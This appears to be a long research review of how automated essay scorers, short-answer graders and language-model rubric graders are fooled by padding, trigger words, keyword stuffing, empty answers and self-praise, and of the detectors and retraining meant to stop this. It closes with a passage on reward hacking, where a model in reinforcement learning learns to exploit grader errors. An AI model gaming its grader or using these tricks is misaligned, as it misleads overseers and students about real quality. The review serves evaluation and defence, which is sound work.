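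Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to score essays altered in ways that the machines had handled badly. Of those who judged essays with added song lyrics, 92 percent scored them lower than the originals, and the average drop was 33 percent. For essays with repeated sentences, about 72 percent gave a lower score and 14 percent a higher one, and the average drop was 16 percent. Some participants saw the original essay's score before they scored the altered one, which may have encouraged them to mark it down. Even so, people responded very differently from most of the machines.

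Relevance also made little difference to the scores. Wikipedia sentences about the essay's topic had much the same effect as song lyrics or sentences about something else.

### Which words carried the score

Singla and colleagues wanted to know why scorers were so hard to disturb. They examined SkipFlow, the memory network and a scorer of their own built on BERT, a language model that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia. For each essay, they calculated how much of the score came from each word, using a method called integrated gradients:

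attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the scorer, x is the essay in numerical form, and b is an empty essay, which should score 0. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the empty essay to the real one. The derivative measures how strongly the score responds to input i at each stage, and the integral adds up those responses. The words' attributions add up to the essay's score, apart from a small calculation error.

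On a question about censorship in libraries, SkipFlow gave the most credit to topical words such as "offensive", "movies" and "censorship", along with "of" and "is". The memory network favoured "to", "of" and "are", and the BERT scorer favoured full stops, "the" and "and".

The researchers then deleted words in order, starting with those that had contributed least. The BERT scorer kept 95 percent of its original agreement with human raters when one word in four was deleted, and the other two scorers did so with even more words deleted. With the memory network, deleting 40 percent of the words changed scores by less than 1 percent, whereas Kabra's cruder deletions of a similar size had lowered them by 20 percent. The shortened essays were often ungrammatical. One began, "In the end patience rewards better than impatience."

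The experiment shows how much of an essay could be removed with little effect on its score, although no student would delete words to gain marks. Word order also mattered little. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by an average of 10 percent for SkipFlow, 2 percent for the memory network and 3 percent for the BERT scorer, and about half of the changes were increases. Shuffling the words had similar effects. Singla and colleagues conclude that the networks behaved like a "bag of words", a model that registers which words occur but not how they fit together. Page's program largely ignored word order in the 1960s because it had no way to measure it, whereas these networks could have used word order but their training did little to make them do so.

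In BABEL essays, rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the scores these neural scorers gave, while more common words such as "celebration" raised them. The scorers did not simply reward long words as e-rater did, so a coach's list of impressive vocabulary might have failed on them.

### Three words that raise a score

Singla and colleagues built a different list that could work very well. They started with a filler phrase, "the the the", and repeatedly replaced each word with the one that would raise scores most, according to the network's gradients. The search needs access to the network's internals, but using the resulting phrase does not, so if it leaked, every test taker could use it.

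Across five questions and three networks, adding the best three-word phrases raised the scores of 41 to 100 percent of essays, and adding twenty-word phrases raised the scores of 61 to 100 percent. Many phrases also raised scores on questions they weren't made for. Two experts in language testing said that essays with these phrases added should lose a little credit.

Many of the words were rare in the training essays and appeared mostly in essays with one score. On one question, "homesickness" was associated with the top score of 3. If the few students who used a word all happened to write good essays, the network can learn to raise the score whenever the word appears. This explains how a scorer can be both overstable and oversensitive. Most words can be removed with almost no effect on the score, while a few change it a great deal wherever they appear.

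### Nonsense and wrong answers in short-answer scoring

A short-answer scorer should be stricter, since a string of unconnected words doesn't state a fact. *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 25,000 fake answers to the ten questions in the Hewlett short-answer contest. Some were random characters or words. Others were lists of nouns from the question and student answers, fragments of real answers, or correct answers with the words shuffled. The researchers counted a fake answer as rejected only if it scored 0.

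In one comparison, a neural scorer agreed better with human raters on real answers than a simpler scorer that counted short sequences of characters and words, with a kappa of 0.77 against 0.67. But the neural scorer rejected only 53 percent of the fake answers, compared with 77 percent for the simpler one. Up to 60 percent of the shuffled answers got at least partial credit.

The simpler scorer gave the random string in the paper's title full marks on a chemistry question because the string contained pairs of letters that were common in good answers, such as "ns", which occurs in "constant", and "kg", the abbreviation for kilogram. On that question, the scorer accepted more than 90 percent of the random-character answers. The neural scorer did equally badly on question 10. The contest data for that question contained random spaces inside words, so the network may have learned to treat broken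 words as normal.

The training answers can matter more than the type of scorer. Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, trained several copies of a simple, non-neural scorer on different sets of answers to the same question. They gave each copy the same fake answers, made from ordinary English text. A copy trained on 300 high school answers accepted all the fake answers, while one trained on 328 answers from paid online workers rejected them all.

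Random characters can expose a fault, but a teacher would spot them immediately. In *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) looked for changes a student could make without arousing suspicion. One science question asked why a seed's root grows first, and the reference answer was that the root takes up water. A student wrote, "The root grew because it needs to help the plant stand up." The scorer marked this wrong, but accepted it when the researchers put "immediately" before "needs".

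The researchers tried inserting 100 common adjectives and 100 common adverbs before the nouns and verbs of wrong answers. The scorers were the pretrained language models BERT and T5, fine-tuned (trained further) on graded answers. The insertions reduced accuracy on school science answers by 10 to 17 percentage points for BERT and 16 to 21 points for T5.

A student in an exam would gain less, because the researchers counted BERT as fooled on an answer if any one of many insertions worked, and the student wouldn't know which one to use. On one set of answers, they found 1,137 insertions that fooled BERT, all in just 26 answers. Before the insertions, BERT had usually given these answers a probability of only 0.45 to 0.65 of being wrong, so sending uncertain answers to a person would catch many of these cases.

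Some of the successful words were more common in good answers. "Higher" appeared 75 times in correct training answers and 27 times in the others. To test whether people would notice the insertions, Filighera and colleagues had seven experienced graders rate 30 answers. Four graders saw the originals and three saw the altered versions. The altered answers seemed less natural but no more correct, and the graders weren't significantly more suspicious of them. None of the graders was a native English speaker, and one said it was hard to tell unnatural wording from poor English.

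### Why duplicating an essay still worked

BERT and its successors produce contextual representations, in which the numbers for each word depend on the words around it, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. A scorer built on such a model has far more information than e-rater about how the parts of a text relate to each other, and should be able to detect that the second half of an essay copies the first.

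Yet repetition, which had inflated e-rater's scores in 2001, still worked on neural scorers. Ravindran and Choi reported in 2025 that an essay scorer fine-tuned from DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, gave essays higher scores when their text appeared twice. According to Laarmann-Quante and colleagues, Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, found that repeating a wrong short answer once or twice could lead a fine-tuned model to accept it.

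This is probably because the training scores still rewarded length and the training set had no essays with duplicated text. Suppose a network could learn either that essays with more words score higher or that essays with more new material score higher. Among good-faith essays, one of 600 words usually contains about twice as much material as one of 300, so both rules predict the human scores about equally well. They predict different scores for a 300-word essay pasted in twice, which has 600 words but only 300 words of material. If no such essay appears in training, minimizing the training error doesn't favor the second rule, even if better representations make it possible to learn.

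Kabra and colleagues found some direct evidence that length mattered. They inserted text into essays, either letting the essay grow or keeping it at its original length. When they inserted text at the start, the share of essays that gained points was 12 percent higher on average if the essay could grow. The share was 7 percent higher when they inserted text at the end, and length made no difference when they inserted it in the middle.

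Exact duplicates are easy to catch without a neural network, since a check for repeated text, like the one in the Texas engine, would stop them before they reached the scorer. Padding with new sentences is harder to distinguish from honest writing.

### Training on gamed examples

If missing examples are the problem, developers can alter real responses, give the altered versions the scores they deserve, and retrain the scorer with them.

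Kabra and colleagues retrained essay scorers on equal numbers of original and altered essays. They lowered each altered essay's target score by the average amount that people had taken off for that kind of alteration. The scorers improved only slightly, and most on the kind of alteration they had trained on. The study also included a BERT scorer that its developers had already trained to resist essays with shuffled paragraphs and essays on the wrong topic. It still gave BABEL essays, which are nonsense that stays near the topic, an average of 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 6, the highest of the five scorers.

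Retraining worked better on short answers. Ding and colleagues added fake answers to the training data of their simpler scorer and found shuffled answers the most useful. These also helped it reject other kinds of fake answer, with only a small loss of agreement with human scores on real answers. Removing single words and character sequences from its measurements made it reject even more fakes, but would have penalized students who misspelled words.

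Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether a repair carries over, using a neural scorer for medical exams. The scorer finds the most similar answer that people have already marked and, if it is similar enough, copies its mark. The exam's rules count a list of several diagnoses as wrong, but a student may still get credit for a list that includes the right diagnosis, because it can closely resemble a correct answer.

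The researchers generated three kinds of gamed answers and marked them all as incorrect. They retrained the scorer with all three kinds, then again without the kind being tested. The table gives the percentage of gamed answers that the scorer wrongly accepted.

| Strategy | Before retraining | Trained on all three | Tested strategy left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
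| Summary of the patient's case | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Right and wrong diagnoses together | 43.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

Training on gamed answers left accuracy on real answers almost unchanged. It protected the scorer against summaries and lists of diagnoses even when those were left out of training, but not against copied words. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues argue that training on the most successful strategy gives the most protection, yet training on the lists did not protect against copied words. The amount of data may be a better explanation. There were 14,657 answers made of copied words and fewer than 600 of each other kind, so leaving out the copied words removed more than 90 percent of the gamed examples. Combining the scorer with several medical language models reduced the figure for copied words to 4.0 percent, even when they were left out of training.

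A program simulated all three strategies, and two of them draw on the wording of the same patient's case. A strategy that students invent could be much less like anything in the training data.

### Detecting what the scorer misses

Singla and colleagues built two detectors to run alongside the unmodified scorers. One looks for trigger words by examining how much each word contributes to the score, since triggers received about three times as much credit as ordinary words. It was 94 percent accurate on essays with triggers it had not seen in training. The other uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how predictable the text is. It flags essays with unusual predictability, because nonsense and shuffled sentences are harder to predict than normal writing. On three questions, it caught all the BABEL essays and at least 98 percent of the shuffled ones, while wrongly flagging less than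 1 percent of normal essays. It caught only 80 to 83 percent of essays in which a program had replaced words with similar ones.

A small trial at a language testing company was more demanding because three experts and 20 paid test takers chose their own tricks to try to fool the company's essay scorer. The detectors caught an average of 92 percent of attempts that used repetition, trigger words, invented words or nonsense, but only 52 percent of those that used bad grammar or repeated part of the question.

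*Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) describes a scorer with a built-in check for irrelevant writing. The scorer had more difficulty detecting essays that repeated only a few sentences, because they remained so similar to the originals. Copied question wording is even harder to detect, since honest students often begin or end an answer by restating the question. A detector strict enough to catch everyone who copies the question to gain marks would also flag many honest students.

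## Language-model graders given explicit criteria

A neural scorer learns its proxies from thousands of human-scored responses. A language-model grader may not need any scored responses, because its input includes the rubric, which most earlier software never applied.

### From a rubric to a score

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used a very simple version of the procedure. They told the model that it was an expert grader and gave it the question, a reference answer, the student's answer and a list of labels to choose from. The model replied with one label and a brief justification. In one example, the question is what mitochondria do, and the reference answer is that they generate most of a cell's ATP, a source of chemical energy. The student wrote that the mitochondria is "the powerhouse of the cell". Nobody has listed "powerhouse" as a synonym,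 so the model has to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Other graders return several judgements. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, studied three commercial models that scored each answer for coverage, reasoning, terminology and the ability to apply an idea elsewhere, then gave a total out of 10 and a comment. The grader in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) receives one criterion at a time and returns 1 if the response clearly and completely meets it, or 0 if it doesn't. The grader in *CoCA* (2026) receives the whole list at once. With yes-or-no verdicts, a program can do the rest:

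total = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each p is the number of points a criterion is worth, and each v is the verdict, 1 or 0. The total is a weighted sum, like e-rater's, but each term is a judgement about meaning. The formula has no term for length or word rarity, so these can affect the total only by changing a verdict.

### What the older failures predict

The earlier scorers suggest five predictions about this kind of grader.

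1. Padding pays. E-rater gave credit for every extra paragraph, and fine-tuned neural scorers raised the scores of essays pasted in twice. A checklist grader has less reason to do so, because a second copy of an answer can't meet a criterion that the first copy missed. New sentences are different. Most criteria add points and few remove them, so each extra sentence is another chance to score. A model may also mistake length for thoroughness, which is presumably why the grading prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) states that length is irrelevant.

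2. Rare words pay. E-rater measured word length and rarity directly. A language model has learned how people use those words, so it can recognise misuse. But well-informed people often write in technical language, and a model trained on their writing may treat the same vocabulary as a sign of knowledge.

3. Naming a criterion passes for meeting it. Edgenuity's software could not distinguish a list of terms from an answer. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a keyword rule accepts the word "delicious" six times over as a restaurant review, and proposes a language-model grader as the remedy. Such a grader can see that a list isn't a sentence. It also has to accept clumsy fragments from honest students, though, and a reference answer shows it exactly how to complete them.

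4. Right terms in a wrong relation pass. C-rater rejected "Peter was thrown by the ball" by a modest margin, and the neural scorers that Singla and colleagues tested largely ignored word order. A modern language model depends on word order for nearly everything it does, which counts against this prediction. It could still come true if the grader checks only whether an answer is on the right topic.

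5. Fixing one trick leaves its neighbours. ETS's detector caught BABEL but probably not a student who pads an essay with memorised words. A language-model grader can take a general instruction, such as to judge meaning and ignore keywords, and this might cover tricks that nobody has thought of. Whether the model follows the instruction is another matter.

### One question and four answers

Suppose a science test asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden spoon in the same room. The rubric gives one point for each of three claims:

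- The spoons are at the same temperature.
- Heat flows from the hand into the spoon.
- Metal carries heat away faster than wood does.

A hurried teacher might instead give one point each for "mentions temperature", "mentions heat flow" and "mentions conduction". The question, rubrics and answers are invented, and the table shows the scores a grader would give if it applied each rubric without mistakes.

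| Answer | Rubric of claims | Rubric of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: "They're both at room temperature. The metal just pulls heat out of your hand quicker than wood." | 3 | 3 |
| Keyword list: "temperature, heat flow, hand, conduction, metal, wood, insulator" | 0 | 3 |
| Rubric restated as a claim: "My answer correctly compares the temperatures, gives the direction of heat flow and explains conduction." | 0 | 3 |
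| Right terms, wrongly related: "Conduction is slower in metal, so its temperature drops and heat flows from the spoon to your hand." | 0 | 3 |

A keyword search for "temperature", "flow" and "conduction" would give the honest answer the lowest score of the four. The language model avoids that error under either rubric. But under the mention-based rubric, it gives full marks to three bad answers because it follows its instructions. The prompt in *CoCA* includes a similar example, in which the response "Apples are red" meets the criterion "Mentions apples".

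Teachers do write such rubrics. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) reproduces one for a postgraduate medical question about treatment options. The rubric gives one mark for each of four options the answer mentions. A bare list is a fair answer there, because the question asks only for options. But a student who lists every treatment they can remember would also get full marks, unless the rubric deducts marks for bad choices.

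Real graders also make mistakes with well-written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies these mistakes, and two of the types match answers in the table. A grader may give points to the keyword list by inferring a claim it never states, or to the wrongly related terms by checking only that they are on topic. When an answer restates the rubric as a claim, the grader may accept the claim without checking it. To prevent this, the prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) instructs the grader to use "the actual answer rather than claims of compliance".

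How these mistakes affect the total depends on whether they occur together. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts each of three one-point criteria 10 percent of the time. A worthless answer then gains 0.3 points on average, whether or not the mistakes are related. It gets all three points once in a thousand attempts if the mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they always coincide because the grader applies one impression to every criterion.

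Some evidence suggests that a shared impression influences a model's scores on different criteria. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the models' scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology correlated at 0.82 to 0.99. Part of this correlation is real, because students who cover more of the material usually reason better too. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that scoring each dimension of an essay in a separate request roughly halved the effect of the shared impression. Grading one criterion at a time should therefore make a lucky full score less likely, though it costs more.

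### Padding and stock phrases on a test of social skills

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested several of the older gaming tricks on one grader. Both work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test they used. Students respond to a difficult situation, such as two friends clashing over how to lead a group project, by saying what they would do or what the people involved should have done. The test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration and problem solving, so spelling and style are not supposed to count. Students take it mainly for feedback, not for admission or a grade.

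The scoring system uses language models from the GPT-5 family to judge whether a response shows particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A regression then combines those judgements into a score from 1 to 5, with weights fitted to human ratings. The company built the system from 26,571 responses by 910 students and reports that it performed about as well as the human raters.

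Walsh and Ivan chose 545 of those responses, covering all 30 questions and the full range of scores, then altered and rescored each one. They report the change as Cohen's d, the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores. Here a d of 0.1 means a change of a little over a tenth of a point.

| Text added to the response | Average length in words | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
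| Nothing | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| A second copy of the response | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A retelling of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 | +0.16 |

Duplication lowered this grader's scores by 0.29 points. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that duplication raised a fine-tuned DeBERTa scorer's scores by 0.93 points on a 6-point scale. Retelling the scenario made responses 77 percent longer but did not raise scores. For this grader, then, the prediction that padding raises scores was wrong about repetition and empty filler.

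Evidence from other systems is less consistent. Mathew, Taher and colleagues, in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found that GPT and Llama models tended to give short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than human raters did, which suggests that length affected the models' scores less than it affected people's. But Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that length did affect the ratings small open models gave when judging how well passages answered a search query. Shortening the passages while keeping their meaning lowered the ratings. Lengthening poorly rated passages raised their ratings, although lengthening highly rated ones sometimes lowered them.

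The only addition that helped in Walsh and Ivan's test was the stock sentence, "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." Its average effect was only 0.17 points, but weak responses probably gained more. The standard deviation of the scores fell to 1.02, compared with 1.15 when the researchers added the sentence naming the skill, so the stock sentence seems to have raised the lowest scores. That gain would matter more than the average to a student with little to say. Nobody tested several such sentences together.

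The two added sentences also exploit a criterion in different ways. "This question is designed to assess collaboration" names the skill but gives no information about the student. In the stock sentence, the student claims to have the qualities being tested. That claim is some evidence on this kind of test, because test takers can only describe how they would behave, and a human rater might give it credit too. Walsh and Ivan did not have people rate the altered responses, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain was undeserved.

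Walsh and Ivan named the broad skill, whereas the language models check for specific behaviours. They did not test answers that repeat those behaviours without explaining how to do them, such as "I would manage our differences and resolve the conflict", which a coached student could write. Their result therefore doesn't show that naming a criterion fails in general.

### Vocabulary and misspelling

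To test how vocabulary and sentence structure affected scores, Walsh and Ivan had a small GPT-5 model rewrite every response at various reading levels, measured in years of American schooling. The simplest versions, at about a third-grade level, scored 2.89 on average. The originals, at grade 10.5, scored 3.11, and the most elaborate versions, at grade 13.2, scored 3.22. One student's answer scored 4.6 both in its original form and when rewritten for a seven-year-old.

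The total difference of 0.33 points is small for a gap of ten school years, and some of it may reflect content lost in the rewriting, since the simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words. A student who replaced the original wording with the elaborate version would gain about a tenth of a point.

This experiment also leaves out the most important version of the trick, because the model that rewrote the responses used its long words correctly, whereas BABEL misused them. Deng and colleagues came closer to BABEL when they randomly swapped words in science answers for supposed synonyms, which reduced the grader's accuracy more than any of their other alterations. In one case, the swaps turned a clear explanation of why topaz is the hardest of several minerals into nonsense, and the grader, which had accepted the original, rejected the new version. E-rater would have done the opposite,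 but the synonyms were not chosen for being rare or impressive, and the grader's stated reason, that the student had named quartz, was wrong because the word does not appear in the answer.

*ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, describes the only trial of BABEL on a language model among these sources, and it did not involve scores. The blogger pasted BABEL passages into the free version of ChatGPT. Asked to evaluate an opening paragraph about war and isolationism, ChatGPT praised its "strong philosophical ambition" but said that some word choices made the meaning unclear. It called a worse paragraph "semantically unstable" and pointed out that brains do not receive neutrinos. It never said that the text was meaningless, and it rewrote both paragraphs into sensible prose.

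ChatGPT detected that the words didn't fit together, which e-rater's formula couldn't do. But it also commented on the nonsense as if the writer had something to say. If a teacher asked for a grade, ChatGPT might give a low one because the words didn't fit together or a middling one because it assumed they had a point, and the comments alone don't show which.

Language-model graders also credit a writer's meaning despite misspellings. Walsh and Ivan changed, deleted or inserted characters at random, and the average score stayed close to 3 until 30 percent of the characters had errors, when many words were barely legible. This tolerance is useful on a test where spelling doesn't count. But it also shows how much a language model can reconstruct from very little, which is a problem when the student has written nothing of substance.

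### Credit for an empty answer

Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers to science questions with the single word "solution". Their grader, an open model called Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, should have marked every one as irrelevant. It marked 4.6 percent as correct and another 5 percent as partially correct. (The paper gives the number of answers as 1,000 in one place and 500 in another.)

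One of the errors, on a question about the masses of the solutions in two cups, shows how this happened. The grader accepted the answer "solution", and its explanation was that the student had correctly said the masses would be the same because the concentrations were the same. The student had not said this. The grader had filled in the reasoning from the question and the reference answer.

The question was about solutions, so "solution" was also a keyword. That may have made the mistake more likely, because the grader could read the word as the start of a real answer. If so, a student who wrote four or five words from the topic would give the grader more to misread and might do better than 9.6 percent. Deng and colleagues did not test keyword lists.

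They did test something close to the rubric restated as a claim, replacing answers with a passage that praised its own concision and organisation and suggested that these should count in its favour. The grader rejected this 95.2 percent of the time. In most of the other cases it gave partial credit. In one error, the grader recognised that the text did not describe the function of a seed coat, but treated it as the student's comment on what an ideal answer would be like. Self-praise therefore fooled the grader rather less often than the one-word answer did. Unlike the invented answer about spoons, however, the passage didn't claim to meet any specific scientific criterion.

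A related set of experiments got much worse results from the same model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews studies of graders that compare an AI system's answer with a known correct one, often in mathematics. When the answer was only a symbol, or a generic phrase used to begin a line of reasoning, Qwen 2.5 accepted it 66.8 percent of the time on average. The figure was 80.6 percent for a Llama model, 14.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for its o1. Prompts, subjects and empty answers all differed from those of Deng and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. But a good result for one model with one prompt is weak evidence of how the same model will perform with another prompt.

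An empty answer is easy to catch before grading, since a program can reject anything with fewer than, say, three words. But a grader can also fill in a longer response from the reference answer, and no simple check will find that. The grading prompt in *QUBRIC* addresses the cause with an instruction not to credit any concept that requires the grader to fill gaps. Another option is to have the grader quote the words in the response that meet each criterion, so that a program can check that they are there. This would have exposed the claim about the two cups.

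### Keywords in search passages

The most direct experiments on keyword stuffing come from research on search engines, where language models rate how relevant a passage is to a query. This is close to short-answer grading, with the query as the question and the passage as the answer, but the models use a scale instead of a list of criteria. The scale typically runs from 0 for an irrelevant passage to 3 for one that contains the exact answer.

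Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models that were current in 2024. They made 100-word passages from randomly chosen words and inserted a query somewhere in each. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26 percent of these passages a relevance score of 3. It was fooled less often when the query's words were scattered through the passage, or when the prompt asked for an explanation or for a judgement of how useful the passage would be. GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper model, was fooled by almost none of the random passages.

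All the models did worse when the researchers inserted queries into real passages about other topics. GPT-4 usually gave these passages a 1, meaning related to the query but not an answer to it. A fluent passage that touches on the topic is harder to grade than a string of random words, and much closer to what a student would write.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as well as human judges agree with one another. Across all the models and prompts, setups that agreed better with human judges tended to make fewer errors on the stuffed passages (a correlation of −0.68), but agreement did not reliably predict which setups were vulnerable to keyword stuffing. In the short-answer contest, too, accurate engines were not always resistant to gaming.

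Yu and colleagues separated the effect of the words from the effect of an answer. They took passages that both people and the models had rated irrelevant, and put one of three sentences at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences were:

- a true answer that avoided the query's words, saying that "these orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives
- a sentence that mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as examples of words that appear together
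- the query itself

The four models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, responded very differently. Google's Gemma gave the top rating to most passages that began with the query, and rated the sentence that merely mentioned the words about as highly as the real answer. Qwen mostly left the passages with mentioned words at 0, and both it and Mistral were fairly resistant to the bare query. One Edgenuity student pasted in the query for every question for a semester, which apparently would have worked on a grader built from Gemma.

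Most of the models also gave the true answer only a 1 or a 2. These low scores may be partly fair, since an irrelevant passage followed the answer. But they resemble the other failure of keyword graders, marking down students who make the point in different words.

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested two language-model judges on text with inserted queries and keywords and found that the effect was generally low or negligible. Together, the three studies suggest that a bare list of keywords works on small or older models and mostly fails on better ones. They don't show how much keyword stuffing would raise a student's score on an exam question, because none of them graded a list like "temperature, heat flow, hand, conduction" against a written rubric. The strongest models they tested are also now well behind the best available.

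### Good terms, wrong science

An answer that uses the right terms to say something false should be harder to detect than a list of keywords, because it reads like a real answer, but the evidence on this is indirect. None of these studies took correct responses, reversed the relations in them and measured how often a language-model grader still accepted them.

Xiaoming Zhai, who researches AI in science education, describes the problem in the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025). When students mentioned a rise in temperature, a language model inferred that they understood the particles were moving faster. A human reader couldn't tell from the same text whether they understood this. Zhai calls this "over-inferring", and it is the same kind of error as giving credit for "solution".

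*Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024) tested Mixtral, an open model that newer ones have since overtaken. Mixtral graded about 35 percent of answers correctly without a list of criteria and about 50 percent with a human-written list. The researchers also had it write its own grading rules. When they showed it answers that people had already graded, the overlap between its rules and the human ones fell from 0.66 to 0.35. They concluded that the graded examples encouraged shortcuts. Neural scorers had also learned shortcuts from graded responses, so adding graded examples to a prompt could bring some of that problem back into a grader that had otherwise avoided it.

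Zhao and colleagues provide newer evidence from 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. The three models' total scores correlated with the teacher's at about 0.8, but their comments were much less like the teacher's. The teacher pointed out a misconception in 15 percent of comments, and in 31.5 percent of those on answers that scored 2 or less out of 10. The models did so in 5 to 7 percent of comments, and no more often on these low-scoring answers. They mainly listed what the student had included or left out, so Zhao and colleagues compare their feedback to a "coverage checklist".

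A grader that only checked whether each topic was mentioned, without examining the claim, would be easy to fool with wrongly related terms. But comments don't reliably show what lowered a score. The models wrote less than half as much as the teacher, and the researchers identified misconceptions by searching for word patterns such as "confus" and "incorrect". A model that gave an answer 2 out of 10 and wrote politely that the answer lacked a correct account of testing may still have detected the mistake.

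By contrast, Deng and colleagues give an example in which the grader caught the error. Their program changed "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", and the grader rejected the altered answer because closing the switch had nothing to do with an alarm. A wrong noun like this is easier to catch than the error in an answer that says heat flows from the spoon to the hand, which contains every expected noun and gets only the direction wrong.

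In a test of a similar weakness, Walsh and Ivan shuffled the responses so that each appeared under a different question from the one it answered. When the two questions tested different skills, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69, and 35 percent of the responses got the minimum of 1. When both questions tested the same skill, the average fell only to 2.38, and 13 percent got the minimum. Those responses still earned, on average, nearly two-thirds of their original points above the minimum.

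The difference arises because the system scores every collaboration question on the same behaviours, so an answer that shows them gets credit even if it concerns the wrong people and the wrong dispute. Test-takers could exploit this by memorising answers. Those answers could score above the 2.38 average, which covers responses of every quality, because a coach would pick the best ones, with general wording that suits most scenarios. Walsh and Ivan recommend a separate flag for unusual responses, partly because many of the misplaced answers did not get the minimum score.

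The *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports a weaker response from another grader. The competition's organisers scrambled questions, replaced them with random text or swapped them between sets of reading material, but their baseline grader's average rating of the answers fell only from 65 to 49. Some of that credit could be deserved, because a scrambled question may still be answerable.

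### Whether a fix covers the next trick

Several grading prompts from 2026 include instructions against keyword stuffing. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) tells the grader to judge "meaning and evidence, not keyword presence", and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) asks it to consider "semantic equivalence, not just keyword matching". These instructions show which mistakes the developers expected, but not how often the grader still makes them. A proper test would have to score the same gamed answers with and without the instruction.

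Resistance to one trick doesn't seem to carry over to others. The judges that Tamber and Lin tested were barely affected by keywords but highly vulnerable to inserted sentences. *Checking the Checkers* describes the same pattern for content-free answers. After researchers found phrases that fooled many graders, others searched each grader's own likely outputs for new ones, which led to wrong acceptances more than 90 percent of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset. That figure is an upper bound. More realistic additions worked 27.5 to 58 percent of the time on graders based on Llama and at most 23 percent of the time on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

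These results come from trying different tricks on unmodified graders, so they don't test the prediction that repairing a grader against one trick leaves it open to similar ones. A test would add a defence against one trick, such as listing keywords, and then measure how much restating the criteria or relating terms incorrectly still raises scores. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues did this for a neural scorer by leaving one gaming strategy out of its retraining. The equivalent for a language-model grader would take less work, because changing a prompt requires no training.

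Having a second model check high scores can catch a wider range of gaming than a list of forbidden tricks. In *PReMISE* (2026), a separate model inspects any response that scores at least 7 out of 10 and decides whether it earned the score or gamed the rubric. The second model doesn't need a description of each trick, but it may miss the same tricks as the first. Running the same grader several times is less useful. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging several runs made essay scores more stable but no more accurate, so a trick that works on most runs would still raise the average score.

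A defence that works may stop working when the supplier replaces the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by as much as 13 percent of the scale. It recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays, and in its test a set of only 20 caught four of the five shifts. A testing agency could add padded answers, keyword lists and confidently wrong explanations to that set to check whether a new version is easier to game before students discover that it is.

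## Training language models against rubric graders

AI developers now use rubric scores as training rewards for tasks that have no single checkable answer, such as giving medical advice. A student who wants to game a grader has to think of a trick and usually gets only a few chances to try it, while a language model in training gets far more. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model games its grader during training.

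### How a rubric score becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The four training studies described here all used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a language-model grader scores each answer against that question's rubric. The program then compares each score with the rest of the group:

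advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

One medical training run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used 12,519 questions, with 16 answers to each and five passes through the whole set, for a total of about a million graded answers. Suppose the grader wrongly rewards an odd phrase that the untrained model uses once in 1,000 answers. A student who tries three tricks will almost certainly miss it, but the training run would produce it about 1,000 times even if its frequency stayed the same. Its frequency actually rises, because answers that contain the phrase tend to score higher than other answers to the same question. The model needs no information about what the grader rewards, and it keeps the habit when it later answers real users.

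### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the grader's score as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

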